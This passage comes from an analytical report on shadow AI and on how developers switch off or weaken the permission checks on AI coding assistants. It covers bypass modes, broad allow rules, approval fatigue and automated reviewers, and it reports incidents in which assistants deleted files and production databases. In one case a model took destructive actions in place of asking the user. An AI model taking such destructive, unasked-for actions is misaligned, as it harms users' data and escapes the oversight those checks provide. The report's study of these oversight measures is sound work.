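
Netskope also tracks which accounts people use. Because the company observes network traffic, its figures don't depend on people's memory or honesty, as survey results do. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of generative AI users who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%.

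*Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives figures from Netskope's next report, which covers June 2025 to July 2026. By then, 30% of AI users used only personal apps and another 14% used both kinds. The remaining 2026 entries, and the earlier years' entries for people with only personal accounts, are calculated from the other figures.

| Share of generative AI users | October 2024 | October 2025 | 2026 report |
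|---|---|---|---|
| Any personal account | 78% | 47% | 44% |
| Any employer-managed account | 25% | 62% | 70% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Personal accounts only | 74% | 38% | 30% |

In the first year, as employers handed out accounts, the share of users who relied entirely on their own accounts roughly halved. This fits the idea that offering an approved alternative reduces covert use. The shift helps employers because a managed account can come with logs and with contract terms on what the provider may do with company data.

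But these are shares of a group that tripled in size in the average organisation over the same year. If an organisation started with 100 people using generative AI, 78 of them with personal accounts, it ended with 300, and 47% of those is 141 people with personal accounts. This calculation is rough because it applies average growth to an overall share, but it shows that the number of people with personal accounts could have risen by about 80% while their share fell by 31 points. It could also be that no existing user switched to a managed account and most newcomers started on one. To find out whether people switched, Netskope would have to follow individual users over time.

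Employers were also blocking apps that year, so people may have moved to managed accounts because they had lost the alternative. Others may have moved their personal use to a phone, which would look like an improvement in Netskope's data. Personal accounts also aren't necessarily secret, since some employers allow them and a company that uses Netskope can see them in its traffic.

Progress slowed after October 2025. Netskope found that the decline in shadow AI levelled off around March 2026 and had since begun to reverse slightly. Over the period of the later report, the share of employees who used AI each week rose from 34% to 59%, so even if the share of them using personal accounts held steady, the number of people doing so would grow. The group using both kinds of account has also kept growing. These people have an approved tool but still use others for some of their work. In its earlier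 report, Netskope attributed this to a lack of convenience or features.

Other evidence also suggests that the quality of the approved tool matters. Compare the Cloud's *What UK IT Managers Are Actually Doing About Shadow AI* describes three organisations that blocked consumer chatbots and bought a safe corporate one. Employees found it much worse than what they had been using, and unapproved use resumed. One had replaced ChatGPT with Microsoft Copilot and eventually bought licences from a different vendor. In a survey covered by Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

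### Employers who provide a chatbot

The best comparison of employers with different approaches comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering the same 11 occupations as the earlier Danish study. By then, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it and only 6% still prohibited it.

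Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation. Where the employer did not encourage chatbots, provide one or offer training, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot for work at least once. The figure was 57% where the employer only provided one, 76% where it only encouraged their use, and 93% where it did both and offered training. The 41% comes from a mix of workplaces that banned chatbots, allowed them or had no policy, so we can't tell from it how many people defy a ban.

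Chatbot use was 16 percentage points higher where employers provided a chatbot and did nothing else. Providing one probably also attracts new users, because total use would not change if it only attracted people who had already been using one in secret. Workers had little reason to hide their use from this survey, which the researchers ran with the national statistics office and not with employers. However, some employers may have bought a chatbot because their staff were already enthusiastic.

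Whether newcomers are a problem depends on what they start using. Someone who first tries AI through a managed account adds some risk, but the employer's protections still apply. Each newcomer adds a harm D to the calculation of how many an open switch can attract before it does more harm than good, and D can be small for an approved chatbot. Newcomers to a coding assistant's bypass mode move to a less protected way of working, so the same number of them would do more harm. An automated reviewer is closer to the approved chatbot, because it still checks the assistant's actions when developers choose it to escape the prompts.

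There is less evidence on H, the harm from hidden use. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and that organisations with a lot of it paid on average $670,000 more per breach. An organisation that can't control which chatbots its staff use may be bad at containing breaches for other reasons, so we can't attribute the whole difference to secrecy.

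## How often do developers switch off the checks on AI coding assistants?

Estimates of shadow AI mostly depend on what employees are willing to admit in surveys. AI coding assistants can instead send their makers data on which prompts users approve and which settings they choose. Anthropic and Amazon have each published usage figures for an assistant, and OpenAI has described what it found among its own staff.

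Anthropic published its figures for Claude Code in August 2026, a week before it began making the automated reviewer the default, so they cover a time when new sessions normally started with permission prompts on. Amazon's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analysed a week of sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, the company's coding assistant. Kiro's bypass mode is a setting called trust-all-tools.

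| Measure | Claude Code | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% | 97.1% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | 13.4% |
| Actions that brought up a prompt | – | 15.8% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | – |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% | – |

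A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode, but the share of developers who use it can be much smaller if heavy users favor it. Suppose 10 heavy users each run 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, while 90 lighter users each run 10 and never use it. Bypass mode would account for 300 of the 1,200 sessions, or 25%, although only 10% of users had chosen it. The 62% figure, by contrast, can overstate the importance of light use, since it includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless test command.

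Both companies counted interactive sessions, in which a person is there to answer. They counted bypass sessions in a disposable container together with those on a laptop full of customer data, so the share of sessions with no protection at all must be lower than 25% or 13.4%.

Developers who leave the prompts on may see a lot of them. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports data from the security company BeyondTrust, whose customers' coding assistants requested about 1.28 million shell commands in four weeks, nearly ten for every instruction from a developer. Many commands need no approval, but in Visual Studio Magazine's tests of the default approvals in Microsoft's code editor, the assistant stopped nine times in one test and 13 times in another (*Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview*, 2026). An Amazon employee quoted by Giri and Raina got 15 requests while setting up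 a single workspace, for commands as basic as `ls`, which lists a folder's contents.

### Is anyone reading the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through the prompts out of habit. In March 2026, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. The company contrasts these requests with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work and which users reject 39% of the time.

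This comparison is weaker than it looks. A developer can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to reject a request to run the project's tests. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes tell the user much more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a complaint that prompts in Claude's desktop app have no option to explain the request, which encourages people to approve it without checking.

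If nearly all requests are harmless, even a careful reader will approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer approved around 99% of the requests in OpenAI staff's own sessions. Kiro's reviewer approved about 97%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models appeared to be irreversible. These reviewers make mistakes too, but their answers show that a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence that people miss dangerous requests, because the testers approved most of those commands.

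### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding assistants. The researchers, from North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma, ran the survey in August and September 2026. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets, without close review.

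Of those 203, 64% often approved at least one type of request without close review. The rates for individual types ranged from 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files, to 36%, for access to the internet or connected tools. Many developers apparently skip close review for only some types of request, which can be sensible if those requests are for low-risk actions.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review their assistant's actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their assistant wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can't make up for this, because an assistant can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without leaving a trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line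 views of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action unread, including destructive commands.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving coding assistants were also less careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used assistants. It seems unlikely that hearing about incidents made people careless. Developers who work fast may also follow the news closely, and people who tick many boxes in one survey question tend to tick many in the next. But the result doesn't support the idea that warning developers about past accidents would make them read their prompts. The 65 developers working on systems where a failure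 could injure someone or cause other serious harm also reported more approvals without close review than the rest, for six of the seven types of action.

A second study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, covered habits in general. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so alike. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of a tool meant to save time.

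People in this study also said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About three-quarters reported checking more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. Approving routine requests unread does little harm if developers really do this, but they have to read a request to tell that it is unusual.

Neither survey shows how common these habits are among developers generally, because both relied on volunteers. Many of them came through social media, and people who feel strongly about permission prompts are more likely to answer questions about them. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because the answers came suspiciously fast. People can also overstate how careful they are. In the Chalmers-led survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read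 the requests carefully.

### Lost vigilance or a different way of supervising?

Claude Code users turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

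Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the work the assistant does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve each step in advance, but watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

The surveys give this some support. In Wu and colleagues' study, 57% of developers said they watched the assistant's output and intervened when needed. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped it, but 40.2% also let it run with little active monitoring, which can hardly count as supervision.

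Interruptions may rise for reasons other than closer watching. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Turning off approval prompts may also account for part of the rise. A developer who dislikes what the assistant is doing can refuse its next request and type a reason when prompts are on, but has to interrupt to say the same thing when they are off. Interruptions would therefore go up even if she paid no more attention than before.

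The study appeared five months after the earliest of these sign-ups, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day or more. People who use an assistant that heavily may also have been keener on automatic approval from the start. To see whether experience changes habits, Anthropic would need to compare the same people's early and late sessions.

The number of interruptions also depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Among Anthropic's employees, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the assistant's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop doesn't by itself show that employees became less watchful, and the rise in interruptions among customers is equally hard to interpret.

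Even if experienced users watch more closely, they may not be watching for danger. Users interrupted Claude Code most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the assistant misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Destructive commands are also harder to stop in time, because a command that deletes a folder can finish before the developer has read it, whereas she has minutes to stop an assistant that is heading in the wrong direction.

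Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers were replacing approval with monitoring. Developers who gave their assistants more autonomy approved more requests without reading them, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards the researchers asked about. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their assistants did.

There is also direct evidence that attention fades in a related task, reviewing code changes submitted by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly did this, across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments on individual lines. The rise was specific to AI, since approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes had not become smaller. Reviewers may have learned, correctly,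 that most of these changes were fine. Still, code review is the kind of supervision that is supposed to make up for unread prompts, and it seems to weaken with experience in much the same way.

So experienced developers probably still supervise their assistants, but they mostly check the quality of the work. The permission prompt is meant to catch dangerous actions, and there is little evidence that anything developers do instead catches them.

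### Rules that let almost anything through

Developers who want fewer prompts can write an allow rule instead of using bypass mode, and half of Claude Code's active command-line users had done so by June 2026. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. These appear to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who had written a rule had one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers only, about a quarter of active users had such a rule.

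Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, though they give no number. In Codex, such a rule lets the command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. They also found one settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, the command that starts Codex with its checks off. Whoever wrote it had kept the prompts on but let the assistant start an unchecked copy of itself without asking.

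Outside researchers have found lower rates by looking for broad permissions in settings files that developers left on GitHub. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 personal settings files for Claude Code in January. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any Node program, and 22.2% allowed the assistant to delete files with `rm` without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything.

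In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 published projects set up for coding assistants and found broad rules allowing commands to run in 2.5% of them. The share was 12.6% among the 533 projects that had a settings file or similar component. They also corrected an UpGuard figure that counted rules allowing the search tool `find` as dangerous because `find` can launch other programs. They had made the same mistake in their own scan until they discovered that Claude Code still asks before using `find` to launch other programs.

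These results don't contradict Anthropic's. If a developer has a broad rule in one of ten projects, a count of users includes that developer, but a count of files finds the rule in only one file in ten. Published files are also an unrepresentative sample. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), saved approvals go into a personal file that normally stays on the developer's machine. Projects made for sharing therefore contain few of them, and UpGuard could study only the files of people who had uploaded theirs anyway.

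Anthropic also reports that the share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in place until someone removes it, so the share can rise simply because people have had more time to write one, even if their behaviour isn't changing rapidly.

### Why write a rule when there is a switch?

Claude Code, Codex, Kiro and GitHub Copilot all have an official off switch. GitHub (2026) announced in its notes on the March releases that Copilot users can choose "Bypass Approvals" for a session. If people only wanted to stop the prompts, the switch would do it more completely than any rule.

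Wu and colleagues did not ask about allow rules, so the reasons for using them have to be inferred from how the tools work and what users say about prompts in general. The obvious reason is convenience, which is also the one Anthropic gives. The option to save a rule appears in the prompt itself, when the developer is annoyed. Bypass mode is less convenient because developers can use it only if they enabled it before the session started. UpGuard adds that after several similar requests, Claude Code may suggest a rule that allows a command with any arguments, such as one that runs any Python script. Some users may have a very broad rule because they accepted such a suggestion. But Anthropic's 49.5% counts rules that people created by hand, so suggestions can't explain all of them.

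Rules can also outlast a session. Approvals for file edits end with the session, but Anthropic makes approvals for shell commands permanent within a project. A developer who turns on bypass mode with a flag has to type the flag every time, unless she makes the mode her default in the settings file. She only has to set a rule once. Anthropic's automated reviewer ignores the broadest rules while it is on, but they remain in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

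Forgotten approvals can also expose secrets. When a developer chooses "don't ask again", the approved command is saved in a settings file, along with any password it contains. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, describes an investigation by the security company Apiiro, which found database passwords, access keys and other secrets exposed this way in 1,994 public projects.

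Some developers may be unable to switch off the checks. Since June 2026, companies have been able to disable bypass mode in Copilot for all their staff, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), and administrators can do the same in Claude Code. Developers who want fewer prompts can still write allow rules, unless their company restricts those too.

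A better reason is that a rule leaves part of the control in place. If a developer allows Python but nothing else, Claude Code still asks before it deletes a file with `rm` or publishes code with `git push`. That helps when the assistant makes an honest mistake with the obvious command, but not when it does the same thing from inside a Python script. Many users probably don't realise how much they permit by allowing Python.

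People seem to want this sort of compromise. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, passwords or sensitive code off limits, and 22.4% of those surveyed refused blanket permission. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When they could set standing rules in advance, they mostly chose "ask". People who decide beforehand seem to want more questions than people in the middle of a task. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

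Developers write broad rules because that is the easiest way to avoid the prompts, and none of this suggests they mean to deceive anyone. But the rules are also hard to see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes a similar point about "always allow" options, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the assistant may do.

### Has the switch replaced hidden evasion?

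Supporters of open off switches expect people to use them instead of covertly evading controls. Coding assistants are a good test because most users have access to the switch and the makers can count who uses it. The claim fails in its strong form, because between a quarter and a half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that left the prompts on but removed most of their protection, even though bypass mode was available.

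A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Without bypass mode, the people behind that 25% of sessions might also have written broad rules, or moved to a tool their employer didn't know about. In that case, the switch has made a good deal of unprotected work visible, though plenty remains hidden. We can't tell from the figures whether rules are more popular than the switch, because one is a count of users and the other a count of sessions. Some developers surely use a broad rule for everyday work and bypass mode for long tasks.

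Makers' figures also leave out covert workarounds in the strict sense. A developer who takes her company's code to a private account with another assistant disappears from one maker's data and appears in another's as an ordinary customer. Broad rules are a milder form of evasion that the maker can count. Counting them tests whether people prefer a visible switch to a less visible setting in the same program, which is not quite the same as testing whether they prefer it to secrecy.

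Anthropic or GitHub could run a better test by comparing users at companies that disable bypass mode with users at similar companies that allow it, before and after the change. If broad rules became much more common where bypass mode was disabled, that would be good evidence that it had been replacing them. If they stayed at the same level, most people who write broad rules would do so with or without bypass mode. The companies that disabled it would also have to check their network traffic for private accounts, since some developers might have moved to another tool.

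## How much protection is lost when the checks are off?

A developer who turns on bypass mode loses whatever protection the permission prompts gave her. Approval rates can't show how much she loses. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted requests that people should refuse, and from records of what went wrong when the checks were off.

### Controls that only look protective

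Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, coined the phrase "security theater" in 2003. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he defined it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One of his examples is the guard in an office lobby who checks photo ID, although nobody has explained what that prevents. Another is the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in American airports after the attacks of September 2001.

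Schneier saw some value in security theatre. TechTarget's *What is security theater?* quotes his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* as saying that it "scares off stupid attackers". Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) goes further, using the example of a maternity ward he visited where every baby wore an electronic ankle tag that set off an alarm at the doors. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or roughly one for every 375,000 births, so there was very little risk for the tags to reduce. But they let mothers relax while staff took the baby away for tests. Schneier argues that people make sensible decisions about risk when they feel about as safe as they are. Theatre can therefore help people who feel less safe than they are, but it does harm when it leaves them feeling too safe.

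A developer who clicks through permission prompts without reading them may believe she is supervising the assistant when she isn't.

In a 2022 essay included in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, Schneier defended paper vaccination cards even though they are easy to forge. He argued that an imperfect check is good enough when a few cheats do little damage, but not when a single failure is catastrophic. Coding assistants can cause minor damage, such as overwriting a scratch file, but they can also delete a customer database, which may be a disaster. In a later paper, Schneier and John Kelsey pointed out that a useless measure can still be rational for the people who choose it, for instance because it lets them tell a judge or regulator that they did all they could. Permission prompts could serve that purpose too. If a user approved the command that wiped the server, her employer and the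 assistant's maker can both say that she made the final decision.

### One dangerous prompt among the routine ones

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a request they should refuse. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

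Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
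| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection as a second check. They refused six of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, or about 5%.

They also did worse in longer sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, some of the drop could be due to differences between testers, since people who click quickly see more prompts in the same time.

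Taken at face value, the results mean that the protection lost in bypass mode depends heavily on what the developer was using before. Suppose an assistant attempts 100 dangerous commands. If the developer answered permission prompts as these testers did, about 86 would run, or 95 late in a long session. In bypass mode all 100 would run, 16% more than the 86. With the automated reviewer on, only 11 would run, so switching from the reviewer to bypass mode would let through about nine times as many.

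The harm D that each newcomer adds is therefore large if she was relying on the automated reviewer. Because the reviewer is now Claude Code's usual starting mode, bypass mode removes more protection from the typical user than it did when most people started with prompts.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were working in someone else's test environment, so a command to erase the disk would not have destroyed anything of their own. They were also paid, and those who wanted to finish had a reason to approve the command. Developers with their own work on the machine would probably refuse more often.

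Other features of the test could have made refusal easier than it is in real life. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. The planted command was also unrelated to the task, whereas an assistant's real mistakes often look like the next sensible step. The lack of real stakes probably distorted the result more, so the true refusal rate among working developers may well be higher than 13.6%. It would have to be several times higher to come near the reviewer's rate.

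Anthropic also sells the replacement, and a company can easily choose test commands that suit its own product without intending to. The experiment also counted only how many dangerous commands the reviewer blocked, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but the experiment doesn't show how many harmless commands it would have stopped. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted that the reviewer was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

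Anthropic also studied real work, where people had something to lose. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the assistant had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

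These percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in one mode than in the other, the share of serious ones would differ even if both modes were equally safe. Developers also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic published no harm rate for bypass mode, so the most useful comparison for judging an off switch is missing.

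### When people do say no

People refused far more often in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which simulated a day of agent work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant that handled email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

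One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. A third group began by writing rules that told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

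| | Approves every action | Model sorts actions first | Writes own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Anthropic's 89% is the score of an automated reviewer working alone, whereas the 53.9% also depends on people's decisions. The model had flagged all seven actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people more likely to refuse, though 18 may be too few to cause fatigue.

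Several differences help explain why Yan's participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw each action described in plain language, including the amount of money or the person who would receive a message, while a developer usually sees a raw command. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers got one dangerous request in a run of routine ones. Yan had also asked participants beforehand what they would want an assistant to do in similar situations, which may have put them on guard.

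Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either, so an artificial setting alone doesn't make people approve almost everything. The prompts therefore probably caused some of the carelessness in Anthropic's test.

Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake in Yan's study. In the group that answered every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably welcome the help. The group blocked about 68% of the other six unrequested actions. The study therefore measured how well people kept the assistant to its assigned tasks, which is a looser test than asking them to spot a dangerous command.

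### Why people's own rules protected them least

The participants who wrote rules were mostly cautious, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 themselves when the assistant asked.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks cautious. In Yan's example, every action involving private data went beyond the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without interfering with those tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do.

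It is less clear why this group said yes more often than the others when asked. Selection could be part of the explanation. The "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions, presumably for the warier participants, so the remaining requests went to people more inclined to approve. But selection can't explain the lower total, because the 39.6% includes those automatic blocks. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety. Yan's data can't confirm this, because the study compared complete systems that differed in several ways.

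The gap between the rule-writing group and the group that approved every action is fairly reliable. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger when only the originally randomized participants were counted. The gap between the rule-writing group and the group with the sorting model is less certain after a correction for the number of comparisons.

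Developers' broad allow rules remove the question, while most of the rules in Yan's study only postponed it. The people who wrote rules in that study still had some protection that these developers have given up, but they used it less than people who had written no rules.

### Are permission prompts theatre?

Permission prompts don't quite meet Schneier's definition of security theater, because they were not designed merely to reassure and they stop some dangerous commands even when the people answering are bored and have nothing at stake. They would stop many more if everyone read them.

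The checks seem to reassure people regardless of how well they work. Participants in all of Yan's groups reported feeling highly in control, although the rule-writers' blocking rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who answered every prompt. Prompts also lack the deterrent value that Schneier allowed in 2003. A guard may deter a nervous thief, but an assistant that has mixed up two folders will propose the wrong deletion whether or not anyone is watching.

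Permission prompts are better described as a real control that weakens with use. At 17% early in a session, they offer weak protection, and at 5% after 50 prompts they are mostly for show, especially if an employer counts each approval as human oversight. The same prompt can be worth keeping for somebody who sees five a day and nearly worthless for somebody who sees 200, so any single estimate of the protection lost in bypass mode is misleading.

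### Deleted files and databases

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the first systematic study of damage to files by coding assistants, examined 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers classified 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage.

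In 80 of the 290 cases, one cause was that the user had let the assistant act without approval. In 31 cases, which may overlap with those 80, users were asked for approval but couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can do anything. Having the prompt on did these users no harm, but it gave them little protection, and reading it more carefully might not have helped.

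Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved files that were wholly or partly lost for good, and another 31% were easy to fix. One user of the coding assistant Cursor turned off delete protection so that the assistant could remove duplicate files. The protection was still off when the assistant later deleted 90% of the project.

In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost nearly all the files on his Mac and acknowledged using full access mode. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, also in full access mode.

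Willison reproduced a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI. Sottiaux had looked into a handful of reports and said the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, with both the sandbox and the automated reviewer off. He said the model would try to use a temporary folder by redefining the setting that holds the home directory's location, then delete the real home directory by mistake. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes him as saying that this happened "extremely rarely" and that OpenAI did not want it to happen even in full access mode.

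Preventing the two losses would have required different protections. Shumer's screenshot showed an `rm -rf` command, which deletes files without moving them to the Trash. An attentive user might have refused it, and a sandbox that confined the assistant to the project would have protected the rest of the disk even if he had approved it. In Lemos's case, the assistant said it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which cleared the database's tables. A permission prompt might have shown only a command to run the project's tests, which almost everyone approves. A sandbox would have helped only if it blocked the assistant's access to the database.

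With full access, losing the sandbox probably reduces developers' protection more than losing the prompts. A sandbox doesn't depend on a person staying attentive, although it doesn't protect anything inside its boundary.

How much protection a developer loses also depends on which checks stay on when the others are off. Claude Code, for example, still prompts before deleting the home directory. OpenAI has since changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion first, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model's system card, in which OpenAI documents its behaviour, had already described it taking destructive actions instead of asking the user.

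### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that serious losses happen with the checks off, but not how much more often than with the checks on. Incident reports cover only the sessions in which something went wrong. Comparing the rates would also require the total number of sessions run in each mode, the great majority of which had no problems.

Suppose, for simplicity, that of the 290 reports, the 80 involving automatic approval all came from sessions with the checks off, and the other 210 came from sessions with the checks on. To compare the risk in the two kinds of session, we would also need to know how common each kind was.

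| Assumed share of sessions with checks off | Reports per session, compared with checks on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 40% | 0.6 times as many |

On these assumptions, the same 290 reports could make bypass mode look more than three times as dangerous as working with prompts, or somewhat safer. The 25% share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode isn't enough to tell which is right, because it describes one assistant in 2026, while the reports cover 13 assistants over two years. Bypass mode is also popular for long tasks, so it could cause more damage per session even if each command were no riskier.

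Reporting may be uneven too. People who approved a destructive command may blame themselves and keep quiet, and people in bypass mode may be just as embarrassed. Dramatic losses get the most attention. The OECD incident database entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) draws on press coverage, so it reflects what the press chose to cover.

Many reports leave out the permission mode. In September 2026, an assistant rebuilding a test environment deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes because it treated links to other folders as ordinary folders. It also damaged the project's Git repository, leaving the file history unrecoverable. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the technical mistake and developers' criticism of the lack of remote backups, but doesn't mention whether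 permission prompts were on, so the case could be an argument against bypass mode or another example of a prompt that failed.

### Attacks with and without a reviewer

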